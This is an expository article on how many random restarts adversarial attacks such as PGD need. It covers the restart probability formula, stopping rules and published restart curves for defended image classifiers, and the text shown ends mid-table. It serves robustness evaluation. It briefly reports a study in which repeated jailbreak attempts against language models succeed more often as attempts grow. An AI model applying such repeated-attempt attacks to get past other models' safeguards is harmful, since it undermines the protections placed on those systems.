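# Random restarts and starting points in adversarial attacks: how many are needed and where to begin

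## What an adversarial attack searches for and why it starts more than once

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. For example, an image classifier that labels a photograph "cat" may label it "truck" after a change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice. Researchers have studied adversarial examples closely since 2013. They are a security problem wherever somebody gains from a model's mistakes, as with a spam filter, and researchers also use them to examine worst-case behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, whereas a deliberate search may find it directly.

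An adversarial attack deliberately searches for an input close to the original that the model gets wrong. The strongest attacks use the network's gradients. They begin at some point near the original input, move in directions that increase a measure of the model's error, and stop after a set number of steps. The search can end at a poor point even when a better one is nearby, and where it ends depends on where it began. Evaluators therefore repeat it from other starting points. The number of runs and the choice of starting points can change a model's measured robustness by whole percentage points.

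### The perturbation ball and robust accuracy

For an input x with true label y, Carlini and colleagues call x′ a valid adversarial example if the distance between x and x′ is at most ε and the model misclassifies x′. The set of all x′ within that distance is the perturbation ball. The usual distance for images is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number in the input. The running example here uses this norm with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. On a scale from 0 to 255, this ε lets the attacker raise or lower every number by up to 8, independently of the others. The ball is therefore a cube in 3,072 dimensions, cut off where pixel values would leave the valid range.

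Real attackers need not stay inside such a cube, and Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited". They defend it because it is well defined and because a model that fails inside the cube will almost certainly also fail under more realistic threats.

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly at every point of the ball. Evaluators rarely know this number, so they measure the share that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. For the running case, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Their measured robust accuracy averaged 53.44%, and the best reached 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images.

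Every such figure is an upper bound on the true one because an attack can miss adversarial examples. Finding a misclassified point inside the ball proves that the model is not robust on that input, but an attack that finds none has checked only a tiny fraction of the points in the ball.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how often a gradient attack misses an adversarial example. They expressed small networks as linear and integer constraints, so that a solver could search exhaustively and either find an adversarial example for each test image or prove that none exists. One classifier of MNIST handwritten digits still classified 95.89% of images correctly under a strong gradient attack at ε = 0.1, while the exhaustive search showed that the true figure was 95.62%. For a network of the same design at ε = 0.4,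 the figure was 60.78% under the attack and the true figure was 51.02%. The attack was far more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the ball.

Exhaustive checking does not scale to the models people most want to evaluate. The one network that Tjeng and colleagues checked on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 misclassified 72.93% of unaltered images. Evaluators of accurate models must therefore rely on attacks, and published attacks have often been too weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attacks, on 49 defended models. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and more than ten percentage points lower in 13 cases.

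### The loss and the update step

What the attacker wants to maximize is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 if the model errs and 0 if it does not. That function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives no direction to follow. Attacks climb a surrogate loss instead, a smoother quantity that tends to rise as the model comes closer to erring. Write z₁, …, z_C for the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to the C classes, and z_y for the score of the true class. The two common choices are:

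- cross-entropy loss: −z_y + log(Σᵢ exp(zᵢ))
- margin loss: −z_y + max over i ≠ y of zᵢ

The margin loss is the highest score among the incorrect classes minus the score of the correct class. It is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input, so if the perturbation ball contains an adversarial example, the point in the ball with the highest margin loss is adversarial.

Cross-entropy can be higher at a point the model classifies correctly than at one it misclassifies. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. The label is right, and the loss is 1.20. At another point, the true class has 0.45 and a single wrong class has 0.55. The label is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy would choose the first point.

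*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two losses perform about equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly ahead on some. Cross-entropy can fail outright when the logits are very large, because the probability of the true class rounds to 1 and the computed gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model that still classified 79.67% of images correctly under their cross-entropy attack, but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack package. Dividing the model's logits by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made a cross-entropy attack far more effective. This is a case of gradient masking, where gradients become uninformative although adversarial examples still exist, and repeating the same attack from new starts is a poor way to overcome it.

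Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to climb. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train them on the resulting examples, a defence known as adversarial training. In the ℓ∞ case each step is

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

where ∇L is the gradient of the surrogate loss with respect to the input, α is the step size and Proj moves a point that has left the perturbation ball back to the nearest point inside it. (The method climbs, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.)

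For the ℓ∞ ball, the projection clips each value to its allowed range. For example, a colour value of 100 might have an allowed range of 92 to 108, with the step size of 2 that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. If the current value is 107 and the gradient there is positive, the step raises it to 109 and the projection brings it back to 108. The image's other 3,071 values are updated the same way at the same time. Other update rules can replace the sign rule. Gowal and colleagues usually begin with Adam, an optimizer that adapts its steps to past gradients, because they found it less sensitive to the step size.

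### How a run ends in the wrong place

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a linear classifier whose input is a single number. It chooses among three classes, the true class is 0, and the attacker may add any δ between −1 and 1 to the input. For a picture like theirs, let z₁ − z₀ = −1 + 0.5δ and z₂ − z₀ = −1 − 1.5δ. The margin loss is the larger of the two.

| δ | z₁ − z₀ | z₂ − z₀ | Margin loss | Predicted class |
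|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 (wrong) |
| −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | −1.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The loss has the shape of a lopsided V with its lowest point at δ = 0. A run that starts left of zero climbs left to δ = −1, where the model misclassifies the input. A run that starts right of zero climbs right, towards class 1, and stops at δ = 1, the edge of the ball. This point is a local maximum, but the loss there is still negative and the label is still correct. More steps will not help, because the projection returns each one to δ = 1.

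A new start can help. If the start is uniformly random, one run succeeds half the time, and at least one of two runs succeeds 75% of the time (the next section derives the formula). Following gradients works better than picking points at random, since adversarial points fill only a sixth of the interval but half of all starts lead to one. In a harder version of the sketch, where the slope that leads to the error covers less of the interval, Gowal and colleagues put the success rate of two runs at 25%. Each restart needs a different starting point, because PGD with a fixed start and fixed settings takes the same path every time on a model without randomness.

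The same failure can occur with a linear classifier, because its margin loss is the maximum of several linear functions and can have a separate peak at the edge of the ball for each wrong class. Gowal and colleagues ran the same test on a million random three-class linear classifiers. Where an adversarial example existed, PGD with two starts found it 96.16% of the time, but only 92.39% of the time when just one of the wrong classes was within reach. Their MultiTargeted attack maximizes each logit difference in a separate run. On a linear model, one run per wrong class is guaranteed to find an adversarial example if one exists. The guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks, because they aren't linear within the ball.

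Mądry and colleagues studied the loss peaks of real networks by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found many distinct local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the final loss values were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that PGD reliably finds about as high a loss as any gradient-based method could.

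Even so, their MNIST results suggest that restarts help. The model classified 91.8% of images correctly under a 100-step attack from a single start, and 89.3% when the same attack ran from 20 starts. The starting point decided the outcome for roughly one image in forty, because even a small difference in loss can separate a right label from a wrong one.

### The restart loop

The full procedure wraps PGD in an outer loop. The version below follows the general algorithm of Gowal and colleagues, specialized to a classifier and the sign update:

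```
given: image x, label y, K steps, R restarts
if the model misclassifies x: count an error and stop
repeat R times:
    draw a starting point x₀ inside the perturbation ball
    for k = 1 to K:
        compute the gradient of the surrogate loss at xₖ₋₁
        take a step and project back into the ball, giving xₖ
        if the model misclassifies xₖ: report "broken" and stop
report "surviving"
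```

Two details affect the result. The attack checks the label after every step, because a run can pass through an adversarial point and leave it again, especially when the loss is cross-entropy. It also resets the optimizer's accumulated state, such as Adam's record of past gradients, at each restart. Gowal and colleagues also let the surrogate loss change between restarts, so MultiTargeted fits into the same loop. The simplest way to choose x₀ is to draw it uniformly at random from the ball.

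An attack with R runs breaks the model at an input if any run finds a misclassified point in the ball. This follows from the definition of robust accuracy, which counts an input as robust only if the model classifies every point in the ball correctly. An attacker who can query the model can also tell when a run has worked and discard the rest.

Evaluations can go wrong if they don't apply this rule to each input separately. Suppose two runs each break 40 images out of 100, with 30 in common. Each run alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, and so does their average, but together they break 50 images, so the correct figure is 50%. Carlini and colleagues ask for the same per-example accounting across different attacks. On one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's evaluation, the four attacks gave robust accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% when scored separately, but only 29.35% of images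 withstood all four.

Adding restarts to the runs already made can therefore only lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. Randomized models need more care because their predictions for the same image can vary from one pass to the next, so a single wrong prediction may be noise. For such models, Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 computations and scored the results over five runs.

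### Counting the cost

Evaluators describe the size of an attack as K×R, with K steps in each run and R restarts. R counts all runs, including the first, so 100×1 means a single start. Compute is measured in gradient evaluations, each of which is one forward and one backward pass through the network for one input. Each PGD step needs one, so a K×R attack takes K times R gradient evaluations for an input that survives. Checking the label adds little compute because the forward pass for the next gradient already yields the prediction, and only the last point of a run needs an extra forward pass. If an attack repeats its runs for several target classes, the total is also multiplied by the number of targets, so 200 steps, 20 restarts and 9 targets take 36,000 gradient evaluations.

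The same total produced the one published result that AutoAttack failed to lower. The defence's developers had used a variant of PGD at 200×180 and reported 52.81%, against AutoAttack's 52.84%. In AutoAttack's own version of PGD, "restart" also means jumping back to the best point found so far whenever the attack halves its step size. That jump happens within a single run and doesn't draw a new starting point, so it doesn't count towards R.

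Because the loop stops at the first success, most of the computation goes to inputs that survive. Gowal and colleagues ran PGD at 1000×180 against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. About 4,450 of the 10,000 test images survived, and each took 180,000 gradient evaluations, for a total of about 800 million before counting the images that broke. Computation on this scale is a constraint for evaluators but rarely for attackers. Carlini and colleagues point out that few reasonable threat models allow an attacker 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000, and the same reasoning applies to allowing one start but not a hundred.

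## Calculating how many restarts are enough

Whether a hundred starts are enough depends on the per-start success probability p, the chance that a given attack, run from a random start, finds an adversarial example for a given input. Tjeng and colleagues describe p in terms of basins of attraction. An adversarial example's basin is the set of starting points from which the attack reaches it, and p is the fraction of the perturbation ball that all the basins fill together. Since attacks most often miss adversarial examples near the edge of the ball, a developer could, as Tjeng and colleagues note, train a network to have many of them just inside the edge, which would make it look robust to PGD when it isn't.

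A truly robust input has p = 0, but gradient masking can also make p zero or nearly zero for a vulnerable input. The calculations below cover vulnerable inputs on which the attack can succeed.

### The restart formula

A single run fails with probability 1 − p. If the evaluator draws each starting point independently, all R runs fail with probability (1 − p)^R, so at least one succeeds with probability

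1 − (1 − p)^R

For a 95% chance of success, (1 − p)^R must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

R ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| p | Restarts for a 95% chance | Restarts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When p, the probability that a single restart succeeds, is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, a 95% chance of at least one success takes roughly 3/p restarts. An input with p = 0.001 therefore needs about 3,000 restarts, or 300,000 gradient evaluations at 100 steps per run.

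The formula holds for any repeated random search. Cordeiro de Amorim (2026), in *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, tests it on a clustering algorithm that can also stop at a poor local optimum. He sets the threshold for p at 0.01 and gets 299 restarts for every dataset, however easy or hard. He also explains that researchers seldom use the formula to choose R because they don't know p. Clustering studies use 10, 20, 50 or 100 restarts, usually without giving a reason.

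The runs must be independent. If two parallel jobs use the same random seed, they repeat the same runs and should count once.

### The three-class example and the linear classifiers

In the V-shaped example of Gowal and colleagues, each restart succeeds with probability p = 0.5, so the formula gives two restarts a success rate of 1 − 0.5² = 75%. In their harder version, two restarts succeed 25% of the time, so (1 − p)² = 0.75 and p is about 0.13. Reaching a 95% success rate takes 5 restarts in the first case and 21 in the second.

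The formula also helps interpret Gowal and colleagues' results on a million random linear classifiers. All of PGD's failures there came from cases with only one wrong class within reach. Two restarts succeeded in 92.39% of those cases, against 96.16% overall. If p were the same in all of those cases, it would be about 0.72. In a version with more classes and one restart per wrong class, PGD's success rate fell as the number of reachable wrong classes fell. They call a small number of reachable classes "the hallmark of good classifiers", so ordinary restarts are least efficient on the kind of model a defence tries to produce.

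Changing the target class at each restart, as the MultiTargeted attack does, raises the success rate on these classifiers to 100%. For a single wrong class t, the difference z_t − z_y is linear and has the same gradient everywhere, so a run reaches its highest point in the ball from any start. If an adversarial example exists, z_t − z_y is positive somewhere in the ball for at least one t, and the run that targets this t ends at a misclassified point. The proof requires the gradient to be constant throughout the ball. In a deep network the gradient varies, so z_t − z_y can have poor local maxima, and p for a targeted run can again fall below 1. Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with ordinary PGD on two of Mądry and colleagues' models, giving each attack the same number of gradient evaluations. On the CIFAR-10 model, which behaves almost linearly near test images, MultiTargeted lowered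 measured robust accuracy to 44.05%, against 44.51% for ordinary PGD. On the less linear MNIST model, ordinary PGD was the stronger attack, lowering it to 88.49%, against 88.89% for MultiTargeted.

### What repeated failure says about one input

An evaluator usually has to reason in the other direction, from R failed runs to the possible values of p. The largest p for which all R runs would still fail 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^R = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/R), or about 3/R. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same approximation to surgeons who have seen no case of a complication in n patients, provided that n is above 30.

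After one failed run, the upper limit for p is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. After 10 failures the limit is 26%, after 100 it is 3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. The 180 restarts that Gowal and colleagues ran on the CIFAR-10 model give a limit of about 1.7% for each surviving image.

3/R limits how often this particular attack succeeds from a random start, and is not the chance that the input is vulnerable. An input with p = 0.0001 is just as vulnerable as one with p = 0.9, because an attacker who restarts the attack enough times will break it. Estimating the probability that the input is robust requires a prior on how common small values of p are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for stating such a prior openly, because cautious upper limits can backfire when used in further calculations.

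The 95% also applies to each input separately. If 100 inputs all have p = 0.01, 299 restarts on each will leave about five of them unbroken on average. A 95% chance of breaking all 100 takes 754 restarts per input.

### From one input to a test set

Each input i in a test set has its own pᵢ and survives R restarts with probability (1 − pᵢ)^R. The expected measured robust accuracy is the average of these probabilities over all inputs. A robust input contributes 1, and an input the model misclassifies without any attack contributes 0.

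In an invented set of 1,000 inputs, the model is robust on 500, so its true robust accuracy is 50%. Of the other 500, 400 have p = 0.9, 60 have p = 0.1 and 40 have p = 0.001. The table shows how many of these vulnerable inputs survive on average.

| Restarts | Survivors with p = 0.9 | Survivors with p = 0.1 | Survivors with p = 0.001 | Expected measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 40.0 | 63.4% |
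| 10 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 39.6 | 56.1% |
| 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.2 | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0% |

After 100 restarts, the expected accuracy is still 3.6 points above the true value. An evaluator could easily conclude that the attack has converged, because going from 50 restarts to 100 lowers the expected accuracy only from 53.8% to 53.6%. A rule such as "stop when ten restarts in a row break no new inputs" gives little protection, since there is a 69% chance that the last ten of the 100 restarts break none.

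Measured accuracy inevitably levels off somewhat as restarts are added. The expected fall in accuracy from the R-th restart is the average of p(1 − p)^(R−1), which for more than a few restarts cannot exceed about 0.37/R, whatever the values of p. At the hundredth restart that is 0.37 percentage points, even for a model that is vulnerable on every input. Measuring the fall when the number of restarts doubles or increases tenfold is a better check than measuring the effect of one more restart, but it can also mislead, as the step from 50 to 100 shows.

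Putting the average p into the restart formula also gives the wrong answer. The 500 vulnerable inputs have an average p of 0.73, which gives about 10 survivors after three restarts, but about 84 would actually survive. The easy inputs raise the average, but after the first few restarts almost all the survivors are hard ones.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in repeated attempts to jailbreak language models with 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the gap between the success rate and 100% shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the restart formula predicts. Averaged over all prompts, the gap shrank much more slowly for most models, as a power of the number of attempts, because a small fraction of prompts had very low values of p. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of p near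 zero behaves like p^(b−1), the average gap shrinks like R^(−b). When b is 1/2, halving the gap takes four times as many attempts. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which was jailbroken on every prompt within the sampling budget and whose average gap shrank faster than any power law.

Image classifiers pose a further difficulty because some inputs really do have p = 0, so the curve levels off at an unknown height. Suppose the 40 hardest inputs in the invented set were robust. The expected accuracy would still be 56.1% after 10 restarts, and after 100 it would be 54.0% instead of 53.6%. An evaluator could not reliably distinguish the two models by their curves, although the true robust accuracy would be 54% with those robust inputs and 50% without them.

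### Stopping rules from global optimization

Researchers in global optimization face a similar decision when minimizing a function with many local minima. In the multistart method, they run a local search from each of many random points and keep the best result. *Bayesian stopping rules for multistart global optimization methods* (Boender and Rinnooy Kan, 1987) derives rules for when to stop based on how often the searches reach minima they have already found.

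They start from a prior in which every possible number of minima is equally likely, and so is every way of dividing the starting region among them. If n searches have found w different minima, Bayes' theorem gives an expected total number of minima of

w(n − 1) / (n − w − 2)

and a probability that the next search finds a new one of

w(w + 1) / (n(n − 1))

If 50 searches have found 4 minima, the expected total number of minima is 4.45 and the chance that the next search finds a new one is 0.8%. The simplest rule stops when the expected total rounds to the number already found, which happens once n exceeds 2w² + 3w + 2. If 10 minima have been found, the rule requires more than 232 searches. *A stochastic optimization algorithm for analyzing planar central and balanced configurations* (2020), which applies multistart to a problem in celestial mechanics, calls rules of this kind inefficient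 for functions with many minima. It instead uses a cruder rule, stopping after a fixed number of steps without a new solution.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan also derived rules that weigh the effort of further searches against the loss from missing a minimum. They tried four rules on seven standard functions with between 2 and 10 minima. On the function with ten minima, only the strictest rule searched long enough, and it ran twice as long as necessary.

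These rules assume that every search starts from a point drawn independently from the same distribution. The distribution need not be uniform, so ordinary random restarts qualify. The rules don't apply to an attack that changes its loss or picks new starts based on earlier runs, because the probability of reaching each optimum then changes from run to run.

The formulas also assume that the searcher can tell when a run reaches an optimum already found. Attacks rarely allow this, given how many distinct maxima Mądry and colleagues found around single images. PGD runs also stop after a fixed number of steps, even if they have not converged. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that on robust inputs under the ℓ∞ norm, these runs often fall into a cycle. If 97 of 100 runs end at different points, the formulas give an expected total of 9,603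 maxima and a 96% chance that the next run will find another. With 98 or more different endpoints, the first formula is undefined. A rule that waits for repeats would keep the attack running almost indefinitely. Cordeiro de Amorim tested another stopping rule that counts distinct optima, and on 19 of his 34 clustering datasets it never stopped within the cap of 1,000 restarts in any of 200 trials.

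An attacker also needs only one misclassified point, not every maximum. An evaluator could try to repair the method by treating all failed endpoints as the same optimum. After 100 failures, the formulas would then give a 0.02% chance that the next run succeeds and a 98% probability that there is nothing else to find. These figures depend heavily on the prior. A prior that spreads p, a run's chance of success, evenly between 0 and 1 gives the next run a 1% chance, which is fifty times higher, and rules out in advance that the input is robust.

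Cordeiro de Amorim's own rule stops when the estimated chance that another restart improves on the best result falls below half of a chosen tolerance, so it doesn't require counting all the optima. Among r independent runs, each is equally likely to be the single best, so the chance that the last one beats all the others is at most 1/r. With a tolerance of 5%, the rule never goes beyond 40 restarts. This works well for clustering, where the median gap to the best known result was about 0.002%, which does little harm. In an attack, a tiny difference in loss can decide whether the label is right, and 40 restarts have only a 3.9% chance of breaking an input that each restart breaks with probability p = 0.001.

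One ingredient of his rule, Good–Turing estimation, carries over better if the evaluator applies it to the whole test set. It uses the number of things seen exactly once to estimate the chance of seeing something new. For an attack, the evaluator would run all R restarts on every input without stopping at the first success, count the inputs that broke in exactly one run, and divide by R to estimate how many more inputs the next restart will break. If each run breaks an input with probability p, the input breaks in exactly one of R runs with probability R·p(1 − p)^(R−1). Dividing by R leaves nearly p(1 − p)^R, the chance that the input survives R runs and breaks on the next.

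This method needs no information about where the failed runs ended, but it uses more compute because it keeps attacking inputs that have already broken. In the invented set, about 3.6 inputs would break exactly once in 100 restarts, which predicts about 3.6 new breaks in the next 100. The true expectation is 3.4. The estimate is less useful for predicting where the curve will level off. About 36 of the 40 hardest inputs would not break in the first 100 restarts, so this method cannot distinguish them from the 500 robust ones.

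## How measured robust accuracy falls as restarts increase

In the invented test set, the inputs with small p determined how long measured accuracy kept falling. For a real model, nobody knows the values of p in advance, so researchers have run the same attack hundreds or thousands of times to measure how accuracy falls. Most of their restart curves for image classifiers date from 2017 to 2022. Newer defences now outperform those models, so the accuracies are mainly of historical interest, but the curves still show how much restarts can matter and when they stop helping.

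The two largest experiments on single images seem to contradict each other. In one, 100,000 restarts all reached nearly the same loss, while in the other, the attack succeeded on some images only from rare starting points.

### Two sets of loss histograms

Mądry and colleagues ran their 100,000-restart experiment on five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, using both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. They drew a histogram of the final losses for each image. The losses formed a narrow cluster on both networks and were much lower on the adversarially trained one. They expected no gradient-based attack to find much better maxima than PGD does, but added that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might still exist.

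Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, drew the same kind of histogram from 10,000 restarts per image, but for networks whose logits were regularized during training. Harini Kannan and colleagues had proposed three such defences. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. Neither needs adversarial examples, so both take little compute. Adversarial logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version.

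The histograms cover an MNIST network trained with clean logit pairing. Mosbach and colleagues marked a loss of −ln 0.1, about 2.30, with a vertical line. Any run that ends beyond the line has found an adversarial example, because the true class then has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine classes must have more than 0.1. The share of runs beyond the line can underestimate p, the chance that a single run succeeds, because a run can also succeed at a lower loss. On some images, PGD crossed the line from only a small minority of starts. If 3 runs in 10,000 cross it, p is about 0.0003, and a 95% chance of success takes about 10,000 restarts.

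The two results are compatible. They come from different networks, and clean logit pairing distorts the loss in a way that adversarial training mostly does not. Five images are also too few to reliably reveal a minority of hard ones. If one image in ten had a tiny p, a sample of five would contain none of them 59% of the time.

Runs that end at similar losses can still produce different labels. Cross-entropy below ln 2, about 0.69, guarantees a correct label because the true class then has more than half the probability. Between 0.69 and 2.30 the label can be right or wrong, so if the losses cluster tightly in that range, a few runs can succeed while thousands fail. More restarts can therefore keep finding additional misclassified images on an adversarially trained network, even when every run ends at a similar loss.

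### Separating the effect of tuning from the effect of restarts

Mosbach and colleagues attacked each of their MNIST networks in three ways, using 1,000 test images and an ε of 76.5 on the 0–255 scale (0.3 on a 0–1 scale). The first attack used common default settings, with one run of 40 steps of size 2.55. The second used one run of 200 steps of size 50, after a search over step sizes and step counts. The third repeated the second attack 10,000 times per image. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, and its last two columns show how much each change of attack lowered it.

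| MNIST network | Default, 1 run | Tuned, 1 run | Tuned, 10,000 runs | Fall from tuning | Fall from restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 | 31.6 | 34.0 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6 | 93.8 | 85.7 | 2.8 | 8.1 |

The default settings were weak because forty steps of 2.55 can move a pixel by at most 102, while the perturbation ball is 153 wide. A run that starts near one edge therefore cannot reach the other. Tuning alone removed about half of the apparent robustness of the two low-compute defences, and restarts then removed most of the rest. Both effects were far smaller on the adversarially trained network, where restarts lowered accuracy by nearly twice as much as tuning did.

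How much of the fall in robust accuracy is credited to tuning and how much to restarts depends on which change is made first. Mosbach and colleagues did not run 10,000 restarts with the default settings, so restarts alone might have produced some of the gain that the table credits to tuning. They also published no results between 1 and 10,000 runs, so the table doesn't show whether most of the fall came in the first ten restarts or the last thousand.

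Restarts changed the ranking of two defences. After one tuned run, adding adversarial logit pairing to adversarial training seemed to raise robust accuracy from 92.7% to 93.8%. After 10,000 runs, the addition appeared to lower robust accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%. Those runs took two million gradient evaluations for each surviving image.

On CIFAR-10, Mosbach and colleagues used an ε of 16, twice that of the running example. Their default attack had 10 steps of size 2 and their tuned attack had 400 steps of size 4. They stopped at 100 restarts.

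| CIFAR-10 network | Default, 1 run | Tuned, 1 run | Tuned, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Adversarial logit pairing, without other adversarial training | 23.6 | 11.7 | 10.7 |

Under the default attack, logit squeezing looked like the best of the seven defences tested. Tuning the attack alone put it behind adversarial training, and 100 restarts left 17 of the 1,000 images unbroken. On the adversarially trained network, tuning lowered accuracy by 8.4 points and restarts lowered it by 0.9. Restarts had less effect than on MNIST, perhaps partly because there were 100 runs rather than 10,000.

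Restarts had a larger effect on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. A network released by Kannan and colleagues, trained with adversarial logit pairing, had 31.8% robust accuracy under the default attack, 10.0% after the attack was tuned and 3.6% after 100 restarts. The attack targeted one randomly chosen wrong class per image. Under the same three attacks, the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell from 25.5% to 19.5% and then to 16.3%.

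### Longer runs against adversarially trained models

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a network against adversarial examples, first on a shrunken version of ImageNet and then briefly on CIFAR-10. With a single start, increasing the attack from 20 to 100 steps lowered the network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach then attacked the same network with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and measured 52.9%.

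The last two figures are not directly comparable because Mosbach used a subset of 1,000 images, and accuracy on a random subset of that size can differ from accuracy on the full test set by about three points either way. The true effect of the restarts could be anywhere from about one point to seven. Even about one point is more than the 0.2 points that extra steps produced, so an evaluator who raises only the step count can wrongly conclude that the attack has converged. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that the defence still beat ordinary adversarial training by 7.1 points, though they compared its accuracy after 1,000 restarts with the baseline's 45.8% under a weaker attack. The weaker attack favours the baseline, so the advantage is unlikely to be an artefact of the restarts.

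The longest sequence of results for one model comes from the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues released as a public challenge. Gowal and colleagues attacked it at ε = 0.3 with several PGD settings.

| Attack on the MNIST challenge model | K×R | Gradient evaluations per surviving image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD as listed on the challenge leaderboard | 100×50 | 5,000 | 89.62% |
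| PGD with a tuned optimizer, loss and step size | 100×50 | 5,000 | 89.03% |
| Tuned PGD | 1000×180 | 180,000 | 88.49% |
| Tuned PGD | 1000×1800 | 1,800,000 | 88.21% |

Tuning lowered measured robust accuracy by 0.59 percentage points with no extra computation. Giving the tuned attack 36 times as much computation lowered it by a further 0.54 points. The last row shows the effect of restarts alone, because the step count stays at 1,000. Increasing the restarts from 180 to 1,800 broke 28 more of the 10,000 test images, which lowered robust accuracy by 0.28 points.

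The results were different for the CIFAR-10 challenge model, where tuning gained almost nothing. The leaderboard figure for a 20×10 attack was 45.21%, and Gowal and colleagues' tuned version reached 45.18%. PGD at 1000×180, which uses 900 times as many gradient evaluations, reached 44.51%. MultiTargeted, which changes the loss, lowered the figure to 44.05% with the same number of gradient evaluations as the larger PGD attack.

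Gowal and colleagues compared plain PGD with MultiTargeted on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, using 200 steps per run and 20 to 180 restarts. Accuracy under plain PGD levelled off, but MultiTargeted kept finding errors on the same images. They report that MultiTargeted did better with one restart per target class than plain PGD did with hundreds of restarts. On a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalizes changes in the model's output, plain PGD with 1000 steps and 180 restarts left accuracy at 53.70%, and MultiTargeted left it at 53.07%. The 63 extra images that MultiTargeted broke had survived 180 restarts of plain PGD, so for most of them the chance p that one restart succeeds was probably below a few percent under the margin loss. Under a loss aimed at the right target class, p was high enough for 20 restarts to break them.

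### Curves that look flat

Several defences have passed a restart test because their measured robust accuracy hardly fell as restarts increased. A clear example is S3TA, an image classifier from *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) that examines an image in several rounds, choosing at each round which regions to weigh most heavily. Zoran and colleagues trained it adversarially on ImageNet and tested it at ε = 16/255 with PGD aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, using 1, 10 and 100 starts. They also tested a ResNet-152 (a standard deep network) and DENOISE, a network with added layers that filter noise out of its internal features.

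With 100 steps per run, S3TA's accuracy was 47.76% after 1 start, 47.27% after 10 and 47.09% after 100. With 1,000 steps, it was 46.74%, 46.09% and 45.78% after the same numbers of starts. Zoran and colleagues concluded that all three models were "quite robust" to multiple restarts. Two attacks in the same paper lowered accuracy much more.

| Robust accuracy on ImageNet | Sign-update PGD, 100×1 | Sign-update PGD, 100×100 | PGD with Adam, 250×1 | Untargeted PGD, 200×1 |
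|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 39.77% | 39.15% | 26.38% | 6.3% |
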